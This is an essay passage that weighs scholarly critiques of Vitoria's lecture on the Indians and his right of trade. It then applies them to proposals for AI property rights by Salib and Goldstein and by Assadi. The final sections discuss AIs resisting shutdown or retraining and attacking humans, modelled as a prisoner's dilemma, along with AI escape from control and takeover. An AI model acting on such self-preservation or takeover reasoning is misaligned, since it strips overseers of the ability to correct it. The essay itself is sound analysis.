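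Anghie's argument begins with Vitoria's proof that the Indians had reason. People with reason can know the law of nations, so they must keep it. But that law gives strangers a right to enter, trade and preach. A ruler who keeps out armed foreigners, as rulers ordinarily do, therefore breaks a law he had no part in making, and Spain may eventually make war on him for it. On Anghie's reading, the Indians are liable to punishment because Vitoria respected their reason, since he could not have accused brutes of this wrong.

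Much of the lecture supports this. Vitoria says that keeping strangers out as enemies is an act of war, and that most of mankind can make a law that binds even those who object to it. Even when he excuses the Indians because they are frightened, he only spares them punishment and does not allow them to close the harbour.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the Indians' reason to their duty to admit strangers. Cano and Molina held as firmly as Vitoria that the Indians were rational owners, but both thought that a ruler could turn foreign merchants away. Vitoria disagreed because he also believed that the division of the earth had left harmless travel and trade open to everyone. His proof of Indian ownership does not depend on that belief. A lower view of the Indians' reason would not have made them safer either, since Sepúlveda held such a view and concluded that Spain could subdue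 them even if they had refused nothing.

A column in ICT, a Native American news outlet, quotes Anghie's later book for the claim that Vitoria treated idealised Spanish practices as "universally binding". They were idealised in that Spain did not follow them itself. Cano pointed out that Castilian law let the king control the entry of foreigners, and the crown had expelled the Jews. Koskenniemi reports a similar criticism from Las Casas and Molina, that no European nation would have let large numbers of armed foreigners enter freely. Vitoria therefore held the Indians to a standard that his own country did not meet, which is arguably worse than imposing Spanish custom on them.

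Anghie misreads Vitoria on religion. Pagden quotes him as saying that Vitoria denied the Indians sovereignty on "the simple assertion that they are pagan". The lecture contradicts this, because Vitoria spent much of its first part arguing that unbelief takes away neither property nor the right to rule. Unbelief does weaken an Indian ruler's position once many of his subjects have become Christians, because the pope may then replace him for a reasonable cause. The pope has this power only because the ruler is an unbeliever. Anghie could have made a sound objection to that rule without claiming that Vitoria denied pagans sovereignty altogether.

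Robert Williams had published a similar attack on Vitoria in 1990. According to Díaz Kayel's *¿Francisco de Vitoria, ideólogo del imperialismo?* (2024), Williams thought that law was the West's most effective instrument of conquest, and that Vitoria was the first to justify conquest by secular and rational norms. She complains that Williams worked only from secondary sources. "Secular and rational" fits the right to trade, which Vitoria defended mostly with reasons he expected a pagan to recognise, but not his titles based on preaching and conversion, which a pagan had no reason to accept.

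Carl Schmitt also noticed how even-handed Vitoria was, and called the manner of his discussion astonishingly objective, but he concluded that this objectivity had let Spain annex Indian land. Schmitt was right that Vitoria no longer treated Christian and heathen territory as different in law. But annexation was only a possible outcome of Vitoria's argument, and Schmitt mistook it for Vitoria's conclusion.

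### Rights that only one side could use

Gregg finds that the lecture declares equality but sets out rights that worked only for Spaniards. Vitoria lets them travel to America, preach there and defend themselves if the Indians attack. He never imagines armed Indians arriving in Spain, taking its natural resources and preaching their own religion. He cites the Gospel of Matthew, which the Indians had never read, to support the right to travel, and uses nothing from their traditions. Gregg adds that Portugal survived sixty years of Spanish rule after Spain conquered it in 1580, while the Spanish invasions ended the Aztec and Inca empires.

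Some of these inequalities come from circumstances, such as who had ships that could cross the Atlantic, and some come from the rules. Vitoria defends the right to preach mainly on the ground that Christianity is true, so Mexican priests who reached Seville would not have had the same right. Nor would a Mexican ruler have had the pope's power to depose a king for the sake of converts. Vitoria's defenders can fairly say that he was not responsible for the difference in shipping, but they can't say the same about the inequality in the titles that depend on religion.

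Gregg overstates the inequality in two places. He writes that, for Vitoria, the Indians had ownership but not jurisdiction, whereas Vitoria concluded that they had held dominium in both public and private matters. He also says that the Europeans allowed them no right of self-defence, but Vitoria held that frightened Indians could fight back, as the French could in Burgundy. This is less than a full right, because it depends on the Indians being mistaken, though a Spaniard who accepted it could not punish them for fighting.

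Gregg traces the trouble to Vitoria's theology and proposes replacing natural law with rights that peoples construct for themselves. He argues that no people would construct itself as inferior. That is probably true, but the people who wanted to conquer America were quite willing to construct others as inferior. Natural law gave Vitoria an answer to them that did not depend on their agreement. Cano and Molina also kept natural law while giving the Indians a much wider power to refuse trade than Vitoria did. Gregg's diagnosis is more convincing on preaching, where Molina kept an exception that he would hardly have made for another religion.

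### What Vitoria was trying to do

One can defend Vitoria against Anghie without thinking that he set out to defend the Indians. Pagden writes in his introduction to Beneyto and Corti Varela that Vitoria was not much interested in the Indians' ultimate fate and wanted to find a legal basis for a situation that already existed. Vitoria called his lecture "demonstrative", which Pagden explains as a discourse meant to set out a truth rather than argue about it. On this view, Vitoria assumed from the start that the Catholic monarchs must have acted rightly.

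Pagden's view goes too far. Vitoria raised the presumption in favour of the monarchs but then set it aside because of the massacres, which he had no need to mention if he only wanted to support the crown. His angry letter of 1534 about Peru is hard to reconcile with indifference to the Indians. He also insisted that any Spanish guardianship had to serve their welfare. But the end of the lecture supports part of Pagden's view, since Vitoria said there that, because of the converts, the king could not lawfully abandon the Indies altogether.

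Koskenniemi describes a more practical purpose. Conquistadors came home uneasy about what they had done and went to the friars of San Esteban for absolution. The friars needed to know whether it was a sin to take an Indian's goods or kill him in battle, and how grave a sin. Vitoria was teaching future confessors, so he needed rules for sorting cases. A priest might hear from one soldier who had fought to save a captive from sacrifice and another who had robbed a peaceful village, and he could not answer both with one verdict on the whole conquest.

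This purpose helps explain why Vitoria stated the lawful titles conditionally. He supposes, for example, that the Spaniards' travels do no harm. Pagden finds this evasive, while Gregg thinks Vitoria assumed it for the sake of argument and knew that the Spaniards had done harm. A teacher of confessors would naturally work out what followed if the travellers were harmless and leave the priest to ask what they had done. The method was less suitable for advising a king, because he had no confessor who could cross the Atlantic and question the Indians.

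Díaz Kayel rejects the idea that Vitoria was an ideologist of empire, because he denied the emperor's claim to rule the world and Charles V rebuked his convent for discussing the Indies. The rebuke is good evidence that Vitoria was not writing at the crown's direction. His arguments could still have been useful to the crown, however, since by rejecting its bad claims he may have left it with stronger ones. Las Casas, who knew the politics of the Indies well, thought that Vitoria had softened some of his conclusions to suit the emperor's party.

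Beneyto, in *Empire, Humanism and Rights*, thinks Vitoria was both a utopian who imagined a community of all mankind and an apologist who looked for grounds to justify the conquest. Beneyto considers it too simple to treat the right of communication as a tool for taking land, because Vitoria believed that dealing with one another was part of being human. This is persuasive about Vitoria's sincerity, and he would probably not have given fourteen arguments for the right to travel if it were only a pretext. But a ruler who obstructed that right could lose his throne whether or not Vitoria was sincere.

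Mantilla proposes to judge Vitoria's ideas by whether he honestly tried to rise above his own culture and consider the Indians' interests. By this test, the ideas could be just for their time if he did, but not if he was making excuses for the conquest. This makes the justice of a rule depend on its author's motives. Vitoria could have considered the Indians' interests carefully and still been wrong to think that a foreign army might serve them. Koskenniemi notes that Georg Cavallar and Pablo Zapatero answered Anghie's side similarly, by pointing to the Spaniards' good intentions and personal courage. Vitoria did show courage, but Anghie objects to what the Indians had to endure under Vitoria's rules.

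### Property and contract without annexation

Koskenniemi argues that historians have paid too much attention to what the Salamanca theologians wrote about Spain's title to rule. In his view, the theologians did more for European power by developing a language of property, contract and exchange that applied everywhere. He calls the result "informal empire", meaning control of a country's resources through private agreements, without annexation. The usual defences of Vitoria do not answer this criticism, which would stand even if Spain had never conquered anyone.

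Vitoria argued that every human being can have dominium, so a Spaniard and a Mexican can each own things and sell them to the other. The law of nations makes their bargain valid wherever they are. He treated such dealings as a matter of commutative justice, which governs what one person owes another, rather than distributive justice, which governs how a community shares things among its members. A bargain could therefore be just if both parties received equal value, whatever it did to the distribution of wealth in the country. A prince who violated these rights without good reason committed a wrong that could justify war.

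In another version of the example, the ruler of the Mexican town keeps his market open to the forty merchants instead of closing it. They buy the best mine in the district at the going price and lend him money to fight his neighbours. After a few years, most of his revenue goes to pay them. He still has his throne, and the merchants have used no force against him, but they now have a large say in what he can afford to do. If he seizes the mine, they can complain that he has violated their property rights.

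Koskenniemi points out that European kings got into the same position. When the emperor Maximilian died in 1519, he owed German bankers eighteen times his annual income, and Philip II later had to spend two thirds of his income on interest. Contracts could restrict even the most powerful rulers in Europe, so a small ruler in America or Asia had more to fear from them.

One passage in the lecture fits Koskenniemi's reading well. Vitoria answers the objection that trade and royal revenue would suffer if Spain had no title by pointing to the Portuguese, who profited from trade without conquest. On Koskenniemi's argument, a people can keep its government and still lose control of its wealth, so such trade is not the clean alternative to empire that a modern reader may take it for.

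Francisco Suárez kept the link between trade and war after Molina had rejected it. In 1613 he wrote that the law of nations had made commerce free, and that anyone who prohibited it without reasonable cause would violate that law. He thought that trade was not strictly necessary to human life, but that nations had to respect it once they had established it. Elsewhere he counted an unreasonable refusal of trade, or of passage along the highways, among the grounds for a just war. Suárez gave foreign merchants more power against a host than Molina had, although he set strict limits on wars to spread the faith.

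But Koskenniemi also records limits that the Salamanca theologians put on contracts. They condemned fraud, coercion and monopoly, and said that the king had to set the price of a necessary good when there were too few buyers or sellers for a fair price to form. Vitoria thought that trading purely for gain endangered the merchant's soul. A ruler could have used these rules to object to a company that was the only permitted buyer of his people's crops. The Dutch broke several of these rules in the Banda Islands, so the language of property and contract is only partly to blame for what happened there.

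It is also hard to say how much of the language came from Salamanca. Grotius often cited the Spanish writers, which is good evidence that he learned from them. But Koskenniemi acknowledges that the Spanish writers took their main concepts from Roman law and medieval Christianity, and Dutch merchants could have found the concepts of contract and property in those sources without Vitoria. The same vocabulary could also support the Indians. Soto used it to argue that foreigners could not take gold from another people's land without their consent, even where nobody was mining it. But the Indians had no court that would enforce such claims, while European companies could use armed ships to enforce theirs.

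### Later uses and the charge of anachronism

Many historians complain that Vitoria's critics judge him by what came after him. Díaz Kayel would reserve the word "imperialism" for the industrial powers of the nineteenth century. She also criticises the Italian jurist Luigi Ferrajoli, who reads Vitoria as describing a society of equal and sovereign states. She says Vitoria used neither "state" nor "sovereignty", and most specialists credit Jean Bodin with the theory of the sovereign state, published in 1576.

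Her warning is useful against anyone who finds a complete modern theory in the lecture. It is less useful as a defense against the main accusation, which a reader can make without modern words like "imperialist". Vitoria asked in his own terms when Spain might depose an Indian lord and take over public dominium, and he answered that under certain conditions it might.

Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History*, defends Anghie against the charge of anachronism by distinguishing historians, who study a concept in its own time and place, from lawyers, who have to follow it into other times and places. Lawyers have to do this because an old text can be a source of present obligations. She argues that ideas from the age of formal empire may still shape the law of countries that have since become independent. Her argument is a good reason to study what Grotius or Adams made of the right to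 trade, but it does not excuse a lawyer who misreports the original text, as Anghie did when he said that Vitoria denied pagans sovereignty.

Pagden replies to the critics that no writer can be held accountable for later misuses of a text. That defense is fair in the case of Sepúlveda, who distorted Vitoria's rule about preaching. It is weaker for the plan to invade China, because Bishop Salazar was using the rule as intended, though he was wrong about the facts. Vitoria shares some responsibility for such uses, because he made a foreign ruler the judge of whether a people had refused without good reason.

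Critics of empire have found support in the same lecture. Fitzmaurice discusses the French jurist Gaston Jèze, who wrote in the nineteenth century, while European governments were dividing up Africa. Jèze argued that civilised powers had no more right to seize the land of "savages" than savages had to occupy Europe. His argument is very close to Vitoria's remark that discovery gave Spain no better claim than the Indians would have had if they had discovered Spain.

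Ferrajoli ends with a partial defence of Vitoria. He calls the law of nations in Vitoria's lecture a right of conquest that justified what Spaniards had already done. But he adds that immigrants can now invoke the freedoms to travel, settle, trade and become citizens that Vitoria claimed for Spaniards. A Spaniard turned away by an Indian town had a king who might send soldiers, whereas an immigrant turned away by Spain today can at most appeal to a court or to public opinion. The immigrant can therefore claim the right of communication without threatening his hosts with the loss of their country.

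## Human ownership beside powerful AI systems: how far the precedent applies

A few recent writers have asked whether people could keep their property if they shared an economy with AI systems more capable than they are. Two of their proposals would let the AI systems own property too. Under current law, an AI system has no rights or duties and belongs to the company that made it.

### Trade as a reason for peace

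In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. They argue from human safety and set aside whether such systems can suffer. The systems they have in mind are roughly as capable as people, can carry out long plans, and have goals that differ somewhat from what their makers wanted. A company that owns such a system gains by shutting it down or retraining it, because a system closer to the company's own goals would be worth more. Either step would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, and to disable anyone who would take the company's side.

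Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

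Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted is also unreliable on its own. For it to keep the peace in this model, humans must treat the AIs well enough that the AIs gain more by obeying than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans must still keep more than 3,000. That is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. A peace treaty would fail because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other.

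Ordinary bargains are small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side would owe damages if it broke the agreement. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and trade continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

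This result is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth just 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking yields more. Patient players who trade often could still gain more than 5,000. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that granting rights early would convince AIs that humans meant to cooperate.

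Trade must also remain worth having. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason, to save its scarcest resource for its most valuable work. If that resource was computer chips, the AI could keep hiring people for a long time, since people do not need those chips to live.

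Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation would fail if energy were the scarce resource, because people need energy too, and an AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve. It would also fail if human labour lost all its value, or if an AI became so strong that it could win a war with almost no loss to itself. People might still own land and minerals that AIs wanted to buy, but this property would protect its owners only until they sold it.

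### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people could keep their property even if nobody wanted their labour. In Assadi's view, AIs that owned property would depend on property being secure. If some of them robbed all humans, the others would wonder whether they were next, and would have less reason to work or invest. Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose private and state wealth is about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and take that wealth. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards.

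The argument holds only if there are many AI systems of differing ability and none can manage alone. A single system that suddenly outgrew the whole economy would have nobody to reassure. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objected that property rights are useful because they help productive people coordinate and invest. If humans produced nothing, he argued, AIs could exclude them and still respect the property of everyone who worked. Assadi replied that AIs also become obsolete. A system that is useful now may later depend entirely on its savings, so it should not support a rule that allows the useless to be robbed. Even a system that never expected to become obsolete might need weaker systems, and under such a rule they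 might refuse to work for it on the old terms.

Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day follow their example. Assadi answered that pigs cannot understand or keep a bargain, and that few people have yet had reason to think about how AIs will judge them.

Assadi's reply about obsolescence works if the AIs see the victims as owners who had stopped being useful. But the AIs might see them simply as humans, and then an ageing AI would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to wars of extermination, and that denying AIs rights would make this division more dangerous. The Spanish debate gives some reason for doubt, because Christians could rely on their custom of not enslaving one another in war without extending it to pagans.

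### Conquests that left some owners in place

Assadi argues from the history of conquest that total expropriation is rare. The conquistadors did not take everything the conquered peoples owned. In the interview, Assadi adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility and that Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. Some royal houses in India kept their estates throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948.

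Assadi's clearest example of rational total expropriation is Tasmania. British colonists there fought a small people who had been isolated for thousands of years and had no central authority to negotiate with. The colonists sent the few survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out, though some people of mixed descent remain. Assadi stresses the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. He concludes that a separate, powerful AI society that suddenly confronted humans would be more likely to expropriate them than AIs that had developed gradually inside human institutions.

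These cases do not support the fear of being next as strongly as Assadi's argument requires. When Filan asked why the Spaniards had ennobled the Aztec royal family, Assadi said that doing so made the country easier to run. The family kept its rank because it was useful to the conquerors, which fits Salib and Goldstein's theory better than a theory meant to explain why even useless owners would be protected.

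Owners can also lose a great deal without losing everything. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to persuade Native American peoples to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could acquire the rest. He calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and thinks it was economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. Andrew Jackson's government later expelled the Cherokees despite its treaties with them. Assadi thinks the expulsion was irrational because it taught other peoples not to trust the United States. He may be right, but that risk did not stop Jackson.

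### Humanity in the Indians' place

Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* compares AI to European ships approaching the Aztecs and the Māori. Lobo warns that even an AI designed to care for people might practise a "benign colonialism", like the boarding schools in Canada and Australia that forced Indigenous children to give up their culture. He notes that humans, unlike the Indians, can still halt what is coming, and proposes that they hold a "Valladolid Debate 2.0" on the risks of AI while they can act on its result. In 1550 the conquerors' own king ordered a pause in the conquests, and the Indians had no power to enforce it.

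None of these writers bases the case on Vitoria. *Los derechos humanos en la era digital* extends his law of nations to people's rights online, which is a different subject. Applying his lecture to property shared between humans and AIs is therefore an inference. It is worth trying because Vitoria recognised the Indians as true owners but still left ways for them to lose their lands, through rules about wrongs, enforcement and guardianship.

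### Who decides that there has been a wrong

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs contract only with "willing counterparties", so a farmer who refused to sell land to an AI would not wrong it. This is closer to Molina, who let owners refuse foreign merchants, than to Vitoria. The proposal would move towards Vitoria's position if it also let AIs demand access to a market that a government had closed.

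Vitoria made the injured prince the judge of his enemy, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely on courts, which they describe as a neutral third party between buyer and seller. An AI that accused a farmer of breaking a contract would have to prove it to a judge and could not simply take the farm. This is closer to Vitoria's treatment of heretics, who kept their goods until a court had condemned them, than to his treatment of the Indians.

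The courts might be less neutral in disputes between humans and AIs, because at first the judges would presumably all be human. An AI might doubt that it would get a fair hearing, as an Indian ruler might have doubted a Spanish court. Such bias would favour human owners, but it would also give AIs less reason to rely on the law.

In the conflict that matters most, no court could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs. A side that believed an attack was imminent would have to judge the danger itself, as Vitoria's princes did. But those princes could punish only after a wrong had been done, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's game a side can attack because it is afraid or because it expects to gain.

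### How much the remedy can take

Vitoria held that a ruler could lose his throne for a grave enough wrong. Liability under ordinary contract law is much narrower. Salib and Goldstein explain that someone who breaks a contract usually owes the agreed price and some legal costs. A farmer who failed to deliver one harvest would owe for that harvest, however much else the farmer owned.

Salib and Goldstein's rules for AIs are harsher. To hold property, an AI might have to accept bans on improving its own abilities without human oversight and on buying weapons or political influence. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. Salib and Goldstein admit that excessive penalties could make cooperation impossible.

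They also expect that if some AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and AI rights would not stop them. AIs that had taken no part could then lose everything they owned. Like Vitoria's Indians, these AIs would be recognised owners who could lose their property because of what others had done. Vitoria sometimes allowed a victor to take compensation from an enemy's innocent subjects, but he did not treat one ruler's crime as cancelling the rights of every Indian people.

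This power to cancel AI rights may be necessary for human safety, but it weakens the promise meant to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein reject giving AIs only a right against deletion, partly because AIs would expect humans to withdraw it. They would answer that contract rights are different because humans profit from trade and so have a reason to honor them. That reason is weakest after a frightening attack, when law-abiding AIs would most need humans to keep the promise.

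People could also lose control of their property without committing any wrong. Vitoria's tentative case for guardianship left the ward's ownership intact but put someone else in charge. Powerful AIs might claim that people understand a new economy too poorly to manage what they own. Assadi's comparison of Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach is a good answer. The man may never understand how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not take over his business. But Assadi adds that this holds only when both belong to the same system of property.

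### What Vitoria's Indians did not have

The Indians had no part in writing the rules that Vitoria applied to them. Humans would write the first laws on AI property, and could decide which systems qualified and what those systems could own. They could also refuse to grant such rights, or withhold them until they understood the systems better. Humans already possess the computers that every AI needs.

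Spain and Mexico had no common court before the conquest, but a farmer and an AI could appear before the same judge. Vitoria's merchants came from a society with its own king and army, whereas AIs would begin inside human companies, using human money and contract law, and many might deal more with people than with one another. If Assadi is right about when expropriation happens, these differences make the Spanish conquest a poor guide to a gradual change, though a better guide to a sudden takeover by a united group of AIs.

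The basis of ownership also differs. Vitoria tied dominium to the capacity to suffer a wrong. Salib and Goldstein compare AIs with corporations, which own property because the law lets them, whether or not anyone can wrong them. A legislature could therefore give an AI property without accepting that it had a natural right to travel, settle or trade. Human ownership would not depend on that grant, so a law revoking the AIs' rights would not affect people's titles to their own property.

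These advantages depend on humans continuing to make the law. Assadi expects AIs eventually to control most property whatever humans decide, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights, but they suggest banning AIs from buying political influence. If that ban failed, AIs could change the definition of a wrong, appoint the judges and raise the penalties, even while people still legally owned their land.
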